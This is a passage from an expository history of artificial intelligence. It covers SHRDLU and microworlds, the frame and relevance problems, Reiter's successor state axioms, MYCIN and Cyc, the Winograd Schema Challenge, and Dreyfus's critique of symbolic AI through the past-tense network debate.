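Lighthill added a postscript about SHRDLU, a program that had revived many researchers' hopes. Terry Winograd had written it for his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It conversed in typed English about a simulated table top with coloured blocks on it. It carried out commands to stack the blocks, queried commands that were impossible or ambiguous, and answered questions about where things were and where they had been.

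SHRDLU's strength was using its knowledge of the table to interpret sentences. Grammatically, the command "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" could mean putting the blue pyramid that is on a block into the box, or putting the blue pyramid onto the block that is in the box. A program with a complete list of the objects and their positions can check whether any blue pyramid is on a block. If none is, only the second reading is possible.

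Researchers called a small artificial domain a microworld. Minsky and Papert, who led the MIT laboratory, defended microworlds by pointing to physics, which made progress by studying frictionless planes before real ones. They hoped researchers could master several microworlds, then enlarge and join them until they covered ordinary life.

Enlarging a microworld causes a combinatorial explosion. Lighthill pointed out that a large computer and very sophisticated programming were only just enough for a slow conversation about blocks. SHRDLU could resolve ambiguities by proof because its world contained so little. In a kitchen or on a street, a program would have to consult far more facts to interpret each sentence, and it would rarely have a complete list of the objects.

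Joining microworlds is also difficult because some facts don't belong to any single one. One program might cover stacking blocks and another might cover shops, where things have owners and prices. Someone who takes a block from a toyshop without paying has stolen it, but neither program contains that fact, because it involves both moving things and owning them. A hundred microworlds form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Most of these combinations need no new facts, but somebody has to find the ones that do. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a deeper objection, that microworlds are not pieces of the everyday world at all. Winograd himself later gave up the approach.

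### The frame problem

The frame problem first appeared as a difficulty in logic. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) wanted a program that would decide what to do by proving that a plan would achieve its goal. They used a notation called the situation calculus, in which each action produces a new situation and each changeable fact holds in some situations but not others. To prove that one person could get into conversation with another by telephone, they had to add the assumption that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number in the phone book.

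Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist who worked on the problem for years, explains why in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*. Suppose that a red object is in the house, and that a program has two rules:

- After someone paints an object a colour, it has that colour.
- After someone moves an object to a place, it is in that place.

Suppose someone paints the object blue and then moves it to the garden. The program can prove that the object is in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because the two rules allow for the possibility that moving an object changes its colour.

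One remedy is to add frame axioms, which state that a particular action does not change a particular property. McCarthy and Hayes estimated that $m$ actions and $n$ properties might require $mn$ of them. Soutchanski (2025), in *Introduction to Situation Calculus*, puts the figure at about $2mn$, because for each action and property a program needs one statement that the property stays true if it was true and another that it stays false if it was false. A program for a world with only 100 actions and 1,000 properties would then need about 200,000 statements, almost all of them as obvious as "opening a door does not change the colour of the cat".

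It would be much easier to state a single rule that everything stays the same unless there is evidence to the contrary, but classical logic cannot express it. Adding a premise in classical logic never removes a conclusion, so a program that has proved that a moved object keeps its colour cannot withdraw that conclusion, even if we add the premise that someone moved the object into a pot of paint.

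McCarthy and Hayes ran into the same limitation when they tried to state the conditions for a successful phone call. The page with the number may be missing, the caller may be blind, or the telephone system may be out of order. They listed seven such possibilities and said the list could go on indefinitely. This is called the qualification problem. Researchers later developed nonmonotonic logics, in which a program can assume that conditions are normal and withdraw its conclusions when it learns more.

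### The Yale shooting problem

Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested whether these logics gave the intended answers. They worked at Yale, and their test case became known as the Yale shooting problem. A person is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits for a while and then shoots the person. Loading makes the gun loaded, and shooting someone with a loaded gun kills them. Apart from that, facts persist unless something abnormal happens, and the logic assumes as few abnormalities as it can. Everyone who hears the story concludes that the person dies. The logic cannot, because two versions of the story satisfy the rules:

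| | After loading | After waiting | After shooting | Abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended version | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded | dead | the shot ends a life |
| Unwanted version | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun unloaded | alive | the gun stops being loaded during the wait |

Each version contains one abnormality, which can't be removed. The logic therefore provides no basis for choosing between them, and it implies only that the victim is alive or dead. Hanks and McDermott got the same result in the three leading nonmonotonic logics.

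One proposed repair was to prefer the version of events in which abnormalities occur as late as possible. This gives the right answer for the gun, because the shot comes after the wait. But if a car has vanished from its parking space by evening, the same rule oddly implies that the thief took it at the last possible moment. Hanks and McDermott also noted that if several years had passed before the shot, it would be reasonable to assume that the gun was no longer loaded. They concluded that the rule for choosing between versions was the real theory of reasoning, and that adding it to the logic afterwards explained very little.

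### Reiter's solution

In 1991 Ray Reiter of the University of Toronto published a solution that needed only classical logic. Earlier researchers had gone through the actions and stated what each one leaves unchanged. Reiter went through the properties and stated, for each one, everything that can change it. The result is a successor state axiom. For a property $F$, an action $a$ and a situation $s$, it has the form

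$$F(do(a,s)) \leftrightarrow \gamma^+_F(a,s) \lor \big(F(s) \land \neg\gamma^-_F(a,s)\big)$$

Here $do(a,s)$ is the situation that results from doing $a$ in $s$, $\gamma^+_F$ lists the ways to make $F$ true, and $\gamma^-_F$ lists the ways to make it false. $F$ is true after an action if the action made it true, or if it was already true and the action did not make it false. For example, the gun is loaded after an action if the action was loading it, or if it was already loaded and the action was not unloading it. Waiting does not unload a gun, so the gun stays loaded and the shot kills the victim.

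This method needs one axiom for each property and one for each action, to specify when the action is possible. The world with 100 actions and 1,000 properties therefore takes 1,100 axioms instead of 200,000. (The logic also needs routine statements that no two actions are the same, but a program can generate these.) The toy world was no simpler in 1991 than in 1969, yet its description had become about 180 times shorter. The length of an existing description gives only an upper limit on a thing's complexity, because somebody may find a shorter one.

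Reiter's method requires someone to list every way in which each property can change. For this and other reasons, Soutchanski describes it as solving the frame problem "sometimes". In its basic form, it covers only actions that happen one at a time, take no time, have fixed outcomes and have no hidden side effects. If a robot takes a cup from a cupboard, for example, any spoon in the cup moves too, and someone must have written that down beforehand. Thielscher (1999) pointed out in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus* that Reiter's successor state axioms reduce what people have to write, but do not by themselves spare the program from inferring, fact by fact, what stays the same.

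Most symbolic programs avoid this work with what Drew McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy. They update the facts that an action is known to affect and leave the rest unchanged. Researchers have since extended the logical solutions to many harder cases, and in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shanahan judges the logical frame problem "more-or-less solved".

### The problem of relevance

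Philosophers had meanwhile given the phrase a wider meaning. Dennett, in *Cognitive Wheels*, tells a story about a robot called R1, whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. R1 pulls the wagon out of the room, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knows this, but has not worked out that pulling the wagon will bring the bomb along. Its designers build a second robot that deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb goes off just after this robot has proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. They tell a third robot to ignore irrelevant side effects, and it is still identifying the ones to ignore when the bomb explodes.

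Reiter's axioms would not have saved these robots. With an axiom that things on a wagon move with it, R1 could have proved that the bomb would come along. But it could also have proved thousands of other things, and the axioms provide no way to choose which proof is worth the time. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". He held that nothing can be ruled out as irrelevant in advance, just as evidence from any field may bear on a scientific theory.

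Programmers could try to write rules of relevance for each kind of situation. When a robot takes a cup from a cupboard to make tea, it matters that the cup can now be filled, but when the robot is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf under the cup is now exposed. The robot then has to recognise which kind of situation it is in, and to do that it has to know which features are relevant. Dreyfus argued that this leads to an infinite regress. A defender of symbolic AI can answer that the regress stops at a set of situations that the robot recognises directly. That may be true, but the rules of relevance don't explain how the robot recognises them.

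Two other replies don't explain how people tell what matters. The first is that a large memory need not be slow, since a search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second. But the user has already decided that bananas and mandolins are what matter. The second, from McDermott, is that a robot need not be perfect, because people overlook consequences too. Simon's work on rules of thumb supports him, and his point does lower the standard a robot has to meet, but it doesn't explain how people manage to overlook mostly the things that don't matter.

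Fodor also questioned the assumption that most things stay the same. As a deliberately silly example, he defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his refrigerator is switched on. When he switches it off, every particle in the universe stops being a fridgeon. The assumption holds only for a sensible choice of properties, and a person makes that choice before a symbolic program starts.

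The philosopher Eric Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, calls the connection between the wider problem and the original frame problem superficial, and he is right that solving one would not solve the other. The wider problem matters more for explaining human thought, because people plainly do pick out what is relevant, while nobody supposes that they store 200,000 frame axioms.

Shanahan and Baars proposed an answer to Fodor in *Applying Global Workspace Theory to the Frame Problem* (2005), based on Baars's theory that the brain has many specialised processes working in parallel and a "global workspace" that holds one thing at a time and broadcasts it to all of them. Each process responds if the broadcast is relevant to its subject. The responses compete, and the winner enters the workspace and is broadcast in turn. If R1 worked this way, the thought of pulling the wagon would reach a process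 that deals with loads, which would predict that the bomb will move. That prediction would then be broadcast, and a process that deals with danger would respond to it. A process that deals with wall colours would not respond, and no central process would have to search all of R1's knowledge.

Shanahan and Baars's proposal explains how a brain could consult a large memory within the hundred or so steps that its slow neurons allow. It is less convincing about how the brain judges relevance. Each specialist has to recognise when a broadcast concerns it, and the competition has to rank danger above, say, the noise of the wheels. The proposal divides one impossible judgement into many smaller ones. This is progress if the smaller ones are easy, but someone still has to show where they come from.

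### Obstacles for any reasoner

In his reply to Lighthill, McCarthy argued that how a problem is solved depends more on the problem than on the solver. Chess seems to require looking ahead, whether the player is made of neurons or transistors, and any solver has to pick out the relevant information from everything it has experienced. By this argument, any reasoner that knows a great deal and has limited time would face both the combinatorial explosion and the problem of relevance. The figure of $10^{123}$ describes chess, so it would be the same for a player with a very simple brain or a very complicated one. Players differ in how well they guess which few lines are worth examining.

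Frame axioms, by contrast, come from writing knowledge as separate sentences. Someone who plans a room with a cardboard model can move the paper sofa without adding a note that the lamp is still where it was. A paper cushion on the sofa moves with it, whereas logic would need a separate rule for that side effect. Ordinary computer memory has part of this advantage, since changing one entry leaves the rest untouched, and McCarthy and Hayes suggested borrowing the idea from programming languages. The qualification problem comes only partly from the use of logic. A broken telephone can surprise anyone, but only a reasoner that must prove its plan will work has to mention that possibility beforehand.

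A model of the room would have shown R1's bomb leaving with the wagon, but R1 would still have had to identify this as relevant. For that reason, some philosophers argue that the relevance problem also arises for neural networks. Fodor went further and considered it a fundamental barrier to any computational account of how people form beliefs. His claim now looks too strong, because large language models are computations and they usually pick out the consequence that matters in everyday stories like Dennett's. They learned to do this in training, without written rules of relevance, and researchers can explain only parts of how it works.

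## Could common sense be written down by hand?

Perhaps the programs that failed in everyday situations knew too little. A robot that knew as much as a person does about wagons, bombs and walls might not need a better way of reasoning. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who had helped build DENDRAL, was the leading advocate of this view. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) called it the knowledge principle in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, writing that a program does a difficult task well "primarily because of the specific knowledge that it can bring to bear".

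Their best evidence was DENDRAL. The atoms of one molecule, with 20 carbons, 43 hydrogens and a nitrogen, could in theory fit together in 42,867,912 ways. Knowing how many bonds each atom can form cut this to 14,715,814. Rules of thumb for reading mass spectra cut it to 1,284,792, and some basic chemistry to 1,074,648. Rules for interpreting a second kind of measurement, nuclear magnetic resonance, then left a single candidate, so the program had nothing to search. That last step required new data as well as new rules, so the reduction was not due to knowledge alone.

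Lenat and Feigenbaum went further and proposed that the main obstacle to artificial intelligence was machines' lack of knowledge. They thought researchers already understood deduction, analogy and other methods of reasoning well enough, and that intelligence required no undiscovered method.

### MYCIN and its rules

Researchers called programs built on this principle expert systems. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and others developed at Stanford in the 1970s, advised doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. It had about 500 production rules, and a typical one ran roughly as follows:

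> If the organism is gram-negative (a standard laboratory stain washes out of it), is rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, then there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*.

To identify an organism, MYCIN collected every rule with a conclusion about identity and tried to establish the conditions of each. It used other rules where it could and otherwise asked the doctor. The 0.6 is a certainty factor, an expert's estimate of how strongly the conditions support the conclusion, where 1 means certainty. MYCIN multiplied this number by the certainty of the weakest condition. If the doctor was only 0.8 sure that the organism grew without oxygen, and sure of the rest, the rule contributed 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Two rules that supported the same conclusion combined as

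$$c = c_1 + c_2\,(1 - c_1)$$

so a second rule worth 0.4 raised the total to 0.48 + 0.4 × 0.52, or about 0.69. The formula is itself a rule of thumb. It counts both rules in full even if they rest on much the same evidence.

In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) tested the program on ten difficult cases of meningitis. A doctor who did not know MYCIN's rules picked the cases from hospital records. MYCIN, five specialists on Stanford's faculty, a trainee specialist, a resident doctor and a medical student prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, put the ten prescriptions for each case in random order, and sent them to eight outside experts, who did not know that one prescriber was a computer.

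| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" or better, out of 80 | Cases in which most experts approved, out of 10 | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 34 to 50 (mean 55.5%) | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 each |
| Trainee specialist | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident doctor | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
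| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but it beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, so we can safely conclude only that it prescribed about as well as specialists did. That was still remarkable for a program with such simple reasoning, though it relied on doctors to examine the patients and record their findings.

The test is weaker evidence about how doctors think. William Clancey, who co-wrote the evaluation, later tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules, and reported in 1983 that the rules left out much of what students needed. One rule excluded tetracycline for children under eight because the drug stains growing teeth, but the program did not include this reason. A doctor who knows it can decide that saving a child's life is worth stained teeth, while MYCIN had no basis for making an exception.

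### Experts without common sense

MYCIN was competent only within its subject. In 1984, McCarthy pointed out that if a doctor reported cholera bacteria in a patient's intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of diarrhoea long before then. MYCIN also did not check that there was a patient. The *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* opens with a message that presupposes the user has a patient with a possible infection. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagined a similar program for skin diseases that diagnosed measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots.

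People also reach the limits of their expertise, but they have more to fall back on. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can use her general knowledge of electronics. If that fails, she can try what she knows about machines of any kind, and finally she can hit it. Lenat and Feigenbaum concluded that intelligence needs very broad knowledge as well as expertise, and that people rarely state most of this broad knowledge because everyone already has it.

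Connecting hundreds of expert systems would not supply common sense, because each one simplifies the world to suit its own task. A program that schedules factory work might record only whether a milling machine is free. If someone accidentally drills a hole through the machine's base plate, a person can see that the machine will still take large parts but that small ones might fall through. The program cannot infer this.

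### The plan for Cyc

Douglas Lenat had begun to write this knowledge down in 1984, at a research consortium in Austin, Texas. He called the project Cyc, from "encyclopedia". Two of his earlier programs, AM and Eurisko, had each produced interesting concepts for a while and then stopped. He and Feigenbaum thought this happened because the programs contained too little knowledge, since what a learner can pick up depends on what it already knows.

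Lenat and Feigenbaum planned Cyc in three stages. First, people would enter a large amount of knowledge by hand. Once Cyc had enough knowledge, it would learn faster by reading than from its human tutors. After it had learned everything humanity knew, it would learn more by doing its own research. They thought the first two stages might take about a decade each and produce a system with "human-level breadth and depth of knowledge".

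They estimated that the first stage would need fewer than a million concepts, about 200 person-years and $50 million. A million, they wrote, is "about all that people know". One of their estimates came from Minsky, who supposed that a person stores four new items an hour for the 200,000 or so hours before adulthood, or 800,000 items in total. They set aside the far larger estimates based on counting neurons and their connections, because nobody knew how the brain stores memories. If they were right, two hundred people could write down an adult's common sense in a year. The economist Robin Hanson later admired Cyc for treating intelligence as mostly a matter of having enough good content.

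### How Cyc's knowledge is written

Cyc's staff read ordinary texts and wrote down what the writers assumed readers knew. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, give the example of a horse that someone leads into a barn "while its head was still wet". Readers know that "its" refers to the horse because horses have heads and barns don't. The person entering these facts then looked for the most general version that is normally true, such as "animals have heads", and added related facts, such as that an animal keeps the same head for life and that two animals don't share one.

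Generalising saved Cyc's staff an enormous amount of work. Cyc needed to include facts such as that no moose is a mouse, and there are on the order of a hundred million of these about the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing. The staff covered them all with one rule, that two groups in the biological classification have no members in common unless one falls within the other. So some of what people know can be written down much more briefly than by listing every fact.

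Cyc's language, CycL, is a form of logic in which a statement can be about other statements. In simplified form, the rule that people love their children is:

```
(implies
  (and (isa ?X Person) (parent ?X ?Y))
  (loves ?X ?Y))
```

The question marks indicate variables, so the rule applies to any person X who is a parent of Y. Lenat and Marcus show how Cyc could use it to work out whether someone who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling:

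1. A daughter is one's child, and people love their children, so this person loves the daughter.
2. A first step is a significant accomplishment, and someone who sees an event knows who did what.
3. Finding out that a loved one has accomplished something significant makes people happy.
4. People smile when something makes them happy, so this person is smiling.

Each rule is true only by default, so the result is an argument rather than a proof. Cyc can find arguments on both sides of a question, and it uses the more specific one. For example, most Spaniards speak mainly Spanish at home, but suppose most people in the city of Vitoria speak mainly Basque. If Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria, Cyc concludes that he speaks Basque.

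Every assertion also belongs to a context, which Cyc's staff call a microtheory. The statement `(ist StarWarsMt (isa Yoda Jedi))` means that Yoda is a Jedi in the context of the *Star Wars* films. Cyc can therefore name several Jedi in that context and answer that there are none in the real world. Contexts save repetition too, since statements in the context for 2023 do not each have to mention the year. By 2023 Cyc had about 10,000 named contexts.

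Cyc's mistakes showed how much people had to spell out. In one early case, it inferred that a bronze statue would still be a statue after being melted into slag. Bronze remains bronze when it melts, but nobody had thought to add that a statue has to keep roughly the same shape.

### McDermott and Smith

Drew McDermott had long worked on expressing common sense in logic, but in 1987, a year after the Yale shooting problem, he gave up on the approach in a paper called *A Critique of Pure Reason*. Supporters of the approach wanted to write down what people know about things like liquids and time before deciding how a program would use it. McDermott objected that this makes sense only if a large share of the inferences people make are deductions, in which true premises guarantee a true conclusion. He thought most are not. A doctor who sees a rash and suspects measles is not making a deduction,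 because other diseases also cause rashes. McDermott argued that researchers cannot tell whether they have written the right axioms without a program that uses them.

Defenders of logic replied that it is a language for stating exactly what a program believes, and that using it doesn't require reasoning by deduction. Cyc came to use logic in this way. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, thinks that Lenat at first saw the search for correct inferences as the main problem. A general method for proving things from Cyc's axioms turned out to be hopelessly slow, so Cyc's staff kept the logical statements but added faster methods for particular kinds of problem, such as balancing chemical equations or working out whether one place is inside another. Cyc had 20 such methods by 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. Around 2013 Lenat noticed that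 the general method had run out of time on more than a million queries in a row, so he switched it off.

This is a good defence of logic as a notation, but anyone who makes it has largely accepted McDermott's point. It also counts against the idea that programs lacked only facts. Lenat and Feigenbaum could answer that methods are knowledge too, but then the knowledge principle no longer contrasts knowledge with reasoning.

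The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith raised a different objection in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991), that Lenat and Feigenbaum had gone straight from a broad hunch to engineering without a theory of what it is to know something. They treated a written fact as meaning the same thing whoever uses it, while Smith held that meaning depends on the situation and on what someone is doing. For instance, "The shop is close" may be true for a driver and false for someone on crutches. Dreyfus similarly held that common sense is mostly skill, which no list of facts can capture.

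Lenat and Feigenbaum had partly answered such objections in 1987. They expected Cyc to know enough about seeing and moving to understand people who do, but not to see or move itself. They also thought that intelligence was still too poorly understood for a theory, and that the way to find the real obstacles was to build a large system and look for unexpected results. Contexts partly answer Smith's point, since they let a statement be true in one situation and false in another. But people have to write the rules for each context, and Cyc has to identify which context applies, which brings back the problem of relevance.

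### What became of Cyc

By 2023, people had spent about 2,000 person-years writing tens of millions of assertions for Cyc by hand. Yuxi Liu's history of the project, whose summary Tsai (2025) quotes in *Obituary for Cyc*, puts the total at about 30 million assertions and the cost at $200 million. Lenat and Feigenbaum had expected to need a tenth of the labour and a quarter of the money before Cyc could learn mostly by reading.

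Cyc never reached that stage. In 1991 Lenat expected it to do so in 1994 or 1995, with about ten million facts. Ten years later he hoped it would have 100 million by 2007, with help from the public. In 2023 Lenat and Marcus admitted that Cyc's understanding of English was "often not good enough", and suggested that a large language model could translate sentences into CycL. The Cyc team had tried this with OpenAI's GPT-3, using a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date, but in the translation the date touched the object.

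Cyc did find customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes work with the Cleveland Clinic on a system to find patients for clinical studies and explain why each one qualified. Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc in its early years, says in Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* that techniques rooted in Cyc have affected most people's lives. But such projects also added specialised knowledge, and Cycorp, which took over Cyc in 1995, published little that outsiders could use to measure how much the common-sense knowledge contributed.

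Cyc was a fair test of the prediction that a hand-written store of knowledge would begin to learn for itself at about the planned size, and the prediction was wrong. It was a poorer test of whether symbolic programs had merely lacked knowledge, because Lenat could always say that the threshold was higher. It did not test whether people think this way. Lenat wrote in *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge* that his goal "is not understanding human cognition". Lenat and Marcus also leave human-like errors and delays off their list of what a trustworthy AI needs.

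### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2011 Hector Levesque of the University of Toronto proposed a test of common sense that any kind of program could take. He called it the Winograd Schema Challenge, because Terry Winograd had devised the first example. It consists of pairs of sentences that differ by a word or two:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too small.

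In the first sentence "it" is the trophy, and in the second it is the suitcase. You can't tell this from the grammar, but you can if you have ever packed a bag. People get more than 90 per cent of such questions right, while guessing between two answers gets half right. In a 2016 contest, the best program scored 58 per cent. Some of the questions had more than two possible answers, so random guessing would have scored about 45 per cent.

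Language models later largely solved the problem without any hand-written facts about trophies. In 2018 Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le of Google replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn, then chose the version that models trained to predict text rated as more probable. This method got 64 per cent of a standard set of 273 sentences right. GPT-2, a larger model from OpenAI, reached 71 per cent in 2019. Later that year, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI reached 90 per cent with a model also trained on thousands of similar questions. These results fit what the AI researcher Richard Sutton calls the bitter lesson, that general methods with more computing power eventually beat built-in human knowledge.

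Critics soon found that some of the questions were too easy. If a tree has crashed through a roof and the owner needs to get "it" repaired, a program can choose the roof just because people often write about repairing roofs. Paul Trichelair and colleagues judged that about 13 per cent of the standard questions had clues of this kind. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues gave credit only when a model got both sentences of a pair right, and models without extra training fell to about chance. OpenAI also found that 45 per cent of the questions overlapped with GPT-3's training text, although GPT-3 did only about three points worse on the rest.

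The Allen Institute's researchers had meanwhile collected about 44,000 new questions, called WinoGrande, and used a program to remove those in which word associations gave away the answer. People scored 94 per cent on these, and the best model of 2019 scored 79. GPT-4 reached 87.5 per cent in 2023, and the leading models of 2026 get nearly all questions of this type right. A group that included Levesque's original collaborators, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, declared the challenge defeated in 2022, but denied that the winning programs had shown common sense. Their caution was reasonable when models still failed if someone slightly changed the question, but it is harder to defend now that models also do well on questions that researchers designed to rule out shortcuts.

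In 1995 Lenat asked how far people would get with something simpler than Cyc. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025) treats his question as still unsettled, although it acknowledges great progress on many of the tasks he had in mind, including translation and understanding speech. The paper proposes a new, open collection of knowledge that people can inspect, for purposes such as checking facts and planning what robots do. It argues mainly that such a collection would be more reliable, since a language model's knowledge is hidden in its weights and comes without guarantees.

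Another reason Lenat and Marcus gave for writing common sense down is that much of it is missing from the text models learn from. Hardly anyone writes that people believe cats can breathe, and when Lenat and Marcus asked ChatGPT in 2023 whether Vladimir Putin believes this, it answered wrongly. But a story about someone rescuing a cat from a smoke-filled house makes sense only if cats breathe and people know it. A model that learns to predict such stories can pick up what their authors took for granted, which is the kind of knowledge Cyc's staff spent four decades writing down by hand.

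## Were symbols and rules the wrong representation?

Cyc's staff assumed that common sense consists of facts that people can write down. Hubert Dreyfus had been attacking this assumption since the early 1960s, when he taught philosophy at MIT. He argued that most of what people know does not take the form of facts or rules, first in *Alchemy and AI*, a paper he wrote at the RAND Corporation in the summer of 1965, and then at greater length in his 1972 book, *What Computers Can't Do*. If he was right, more facts would not have rescued symbolic AI.

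### Four assumptions

Dreyfus attributed four assumptions to AI researchers, and held that their project needed at least one of them:

- The biological assumption is that neurons work like on/off switches, so that the brain processes information in discrete steps.
- The psychological assumption is that the mind works on pieces of information according to formal rules, whatever the neurons are doing.
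- The epistemological assumption is that a formal system can express all knowledge, even if people do not hold it in that form.
- The ontological assumption is that the world consists of independent facts, each of which a symbol can represent on its own.

A researcher could give up some of these assumptions and keep others. By the early 1970s few still believed the biological assumption, since the firing of neurons also varies continuously. McCarthy didn't need the psychological assumption, because he wanted programs to represent common sense in logic whether or not people do. Newell and Simon did need it, because they were trying to explain how people think.

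### Facts and their background

Dreyfus's main argument is aimed at the idea of independent facts. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (the second is his brother Stuart, an engineer) base it on the philosophers Ludwig Wittgenstein and Martin Heidegger. It goes roughly like this:

1. A situation does not come already divided into facts. What counts as a part of a chair depends on whether someone wants to sit on it, mend it or burn it.
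2. These purposes belong to a wider network of tools, roles and customs. A hammer is for driving nails, nails are for holding boards together, and boards are for building the houses that people want to live in. This network is the background.
3. If somebody writes the background down as further facts, those facts also need a background before anyone can apply them, so the list never ends.
4. People manage because most of their background is not a set of beliefs. It is know-how, the ability to respond suitably in a vast number of particular cases.

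The brothers support their claim that the list never ends partly with history. The philosopher Edmund Husserl spent about 25 years trying to spell out what people take for granted about ordinary objects. He kept having to include more of people's everyday understanding, and at 75 he called the work an "infinite task".

Dreyfus and Dreyfus's example of know-how is a child who plays with liquids and solids every day for several years. The child learns what typical liquids do and how to handle them. When researchers tried to express this understanding as rules, the rules either took common sense to apply or were too complicated for a child to plausibly have in mind. Dreyfus and Dreyfus suggest that nobody has found a theory of everyday physics because none exists.

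This last suggestion goes beyond their evidence. Many failed attempts to write a theory give some reason to doubt that a short one exists, but a long one might still exist. The argument is also narrower than the title of the 1972 book implies. A neural network is a computer program too, and the brothers thought that networks might have know-how without a theory. They denied that the program's rules would be about cups, nails and liquids.

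### The replies, and Dreyfus's forecasts

Most AI researchers did not answer the argument, and Newell later conceded that the published replies had "simply not engaged this issue". Papert dismissed a third of the 1965 paper as gossip, and Simon called it "garbage". Papert also arranged for Dreyfus to play chess against a program called Mac Hack, and Dreyfus lost. Dreyfus protested that he had never said a computer could not play chess. The game was irrelevant to his argument because chess is one of the few activities that need hardly any background.

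Minsky's work contained a more serious reply, although he did not present it as one. In 1973 he proposed a data structure called a frame (unrelated to the frame problem), which describes a stereotyped situation such as a child's birthday party. It has slots for the details, already filled with what one would normally expect, such as a cake. On this view the background is just a very large set of expectations. Dreyfus and Dreyfus answered that Husserl had made almost the same proposal, and that it had led to his infinite task. A frame also does not explain how a program recognises that it is at a birthday party. In 1982 Minsky told a reporter that AI was "one of the hardest" problems science had ever taken on.

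Other researchers argued that the problem of common-sense knowledge must have a solution, because people have solved it. The human example shows that a physical system can have common sense, but not that the system stores it as knowledge in the sense these researchers meant, which was the point in dispute.

Dreyfus was largely right about writing common sense down as rules, but too pessimistic about what a machine could pick up from text. In 1965 he said that Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions would fail, and they did. He also expected attempts to write down common sense to stall, as Cyc did. In 2007 he said, "I figure I won and it's over." But he had also suggested in 1965 that AI as a whole would soon reach limits it could not pass. In 1988 he and his brother suspected that a network might generalise as people do only if it had the brain's size, structure and starting connections,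 as well as human needs, emotions and a humanlike body. Large language models have no body and a structure unlike the brain's, yet they answer everyday questions such as Levesque's about the trophy and the suitcase.

### Knowledge spread across connections

Know-how that nobody can put into words may sound mysterious, but even a tiny neural network has something like it. Suppose that one output unit receives signals from four inputs, each either +1 or −1. It should answer yes (+1) to patterns A and C and no (−1) to pattern B. A simple way to train it is to take each pattern in turn and add to each weight a quarter of the input multiplied by the right answer. The weights end up as 0.25, 0.75, −0.25 and 0.25, which give these results:

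| Pattern | Inputs | Right answer | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1, +1, +1, +1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | +1, −1, +1, −1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | +1, +1, −1, −1 | +1 | +1 |

Four numbers now hold three memories, and no number belongs to just one memory. The second weight is 0.75 because each of the three patterns raised it by 0.25. Cutting any one of the four connections changes the size of every sum, but all three sums keep the right sign. In a program with a separate rule for each pattern, deleting a rule would destroy one answer and leave the other two intact. Researchers call the network's way of storing information a distributed representation. In the 1980s, the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland explained that such a network stores connection strengths that let it re-create each pattern when needed, rather than a copy of the pattern.

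Dreyfus and Dreyfus thought such networks supported their view. They discuss one that Geoffrey Hinton trained on facts about family relationships. A few of its units roughly matched features people would use, such as generation and nationality, but most matched nothing people have a word for. Training a network on one more fact can also change what some of its units respond to. The brothers inferred that a network can master a subject without having a theory of it. This inference was hasty, because a pattern across many units can have a clear structure even when no single unit does, just as a photograph can show a face although no single dot does.

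### The past-tense debate

In 1986 Rumelhart and McClelland applied distributed representation to the English past tense, which looked like a clear case of a rule. English speakers form most past tenses by adding "-ed". Children do this even with invented verbs, so they cannot simply be remembering words they have heard. But about 170 common verbs, such as "go" and "sing", are irregular. Children often say "came" correctly at first, then "comed" for a while, and finally "came" again. A natural explanation for "comed" is that they have discovered a rule and are applying it too widely.

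Rumelhart and McClelland built a network that learned past tenses without anyone giving it a rule. Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, describe how it worked:

1. It split each verb into overlapping groups of three sounds, counting the edges of the word as sounds. "Cat" would become edge-c-a, c-a-t and a-t-edge.
2. It turned each group into combinations of features, such as "vowel, then unvoiced consonant, then stop".
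3. Every input feature had a connection to every output feature, and the network adjusted the weights much as a perceptron does, using 506 verbs, of which 98 were irregular.
4. To read the answer, Rumelhart and McClelland listed likely past tenses by hand, such as "broke", "brake" and "braked", and picked the one whose features best matched the output.

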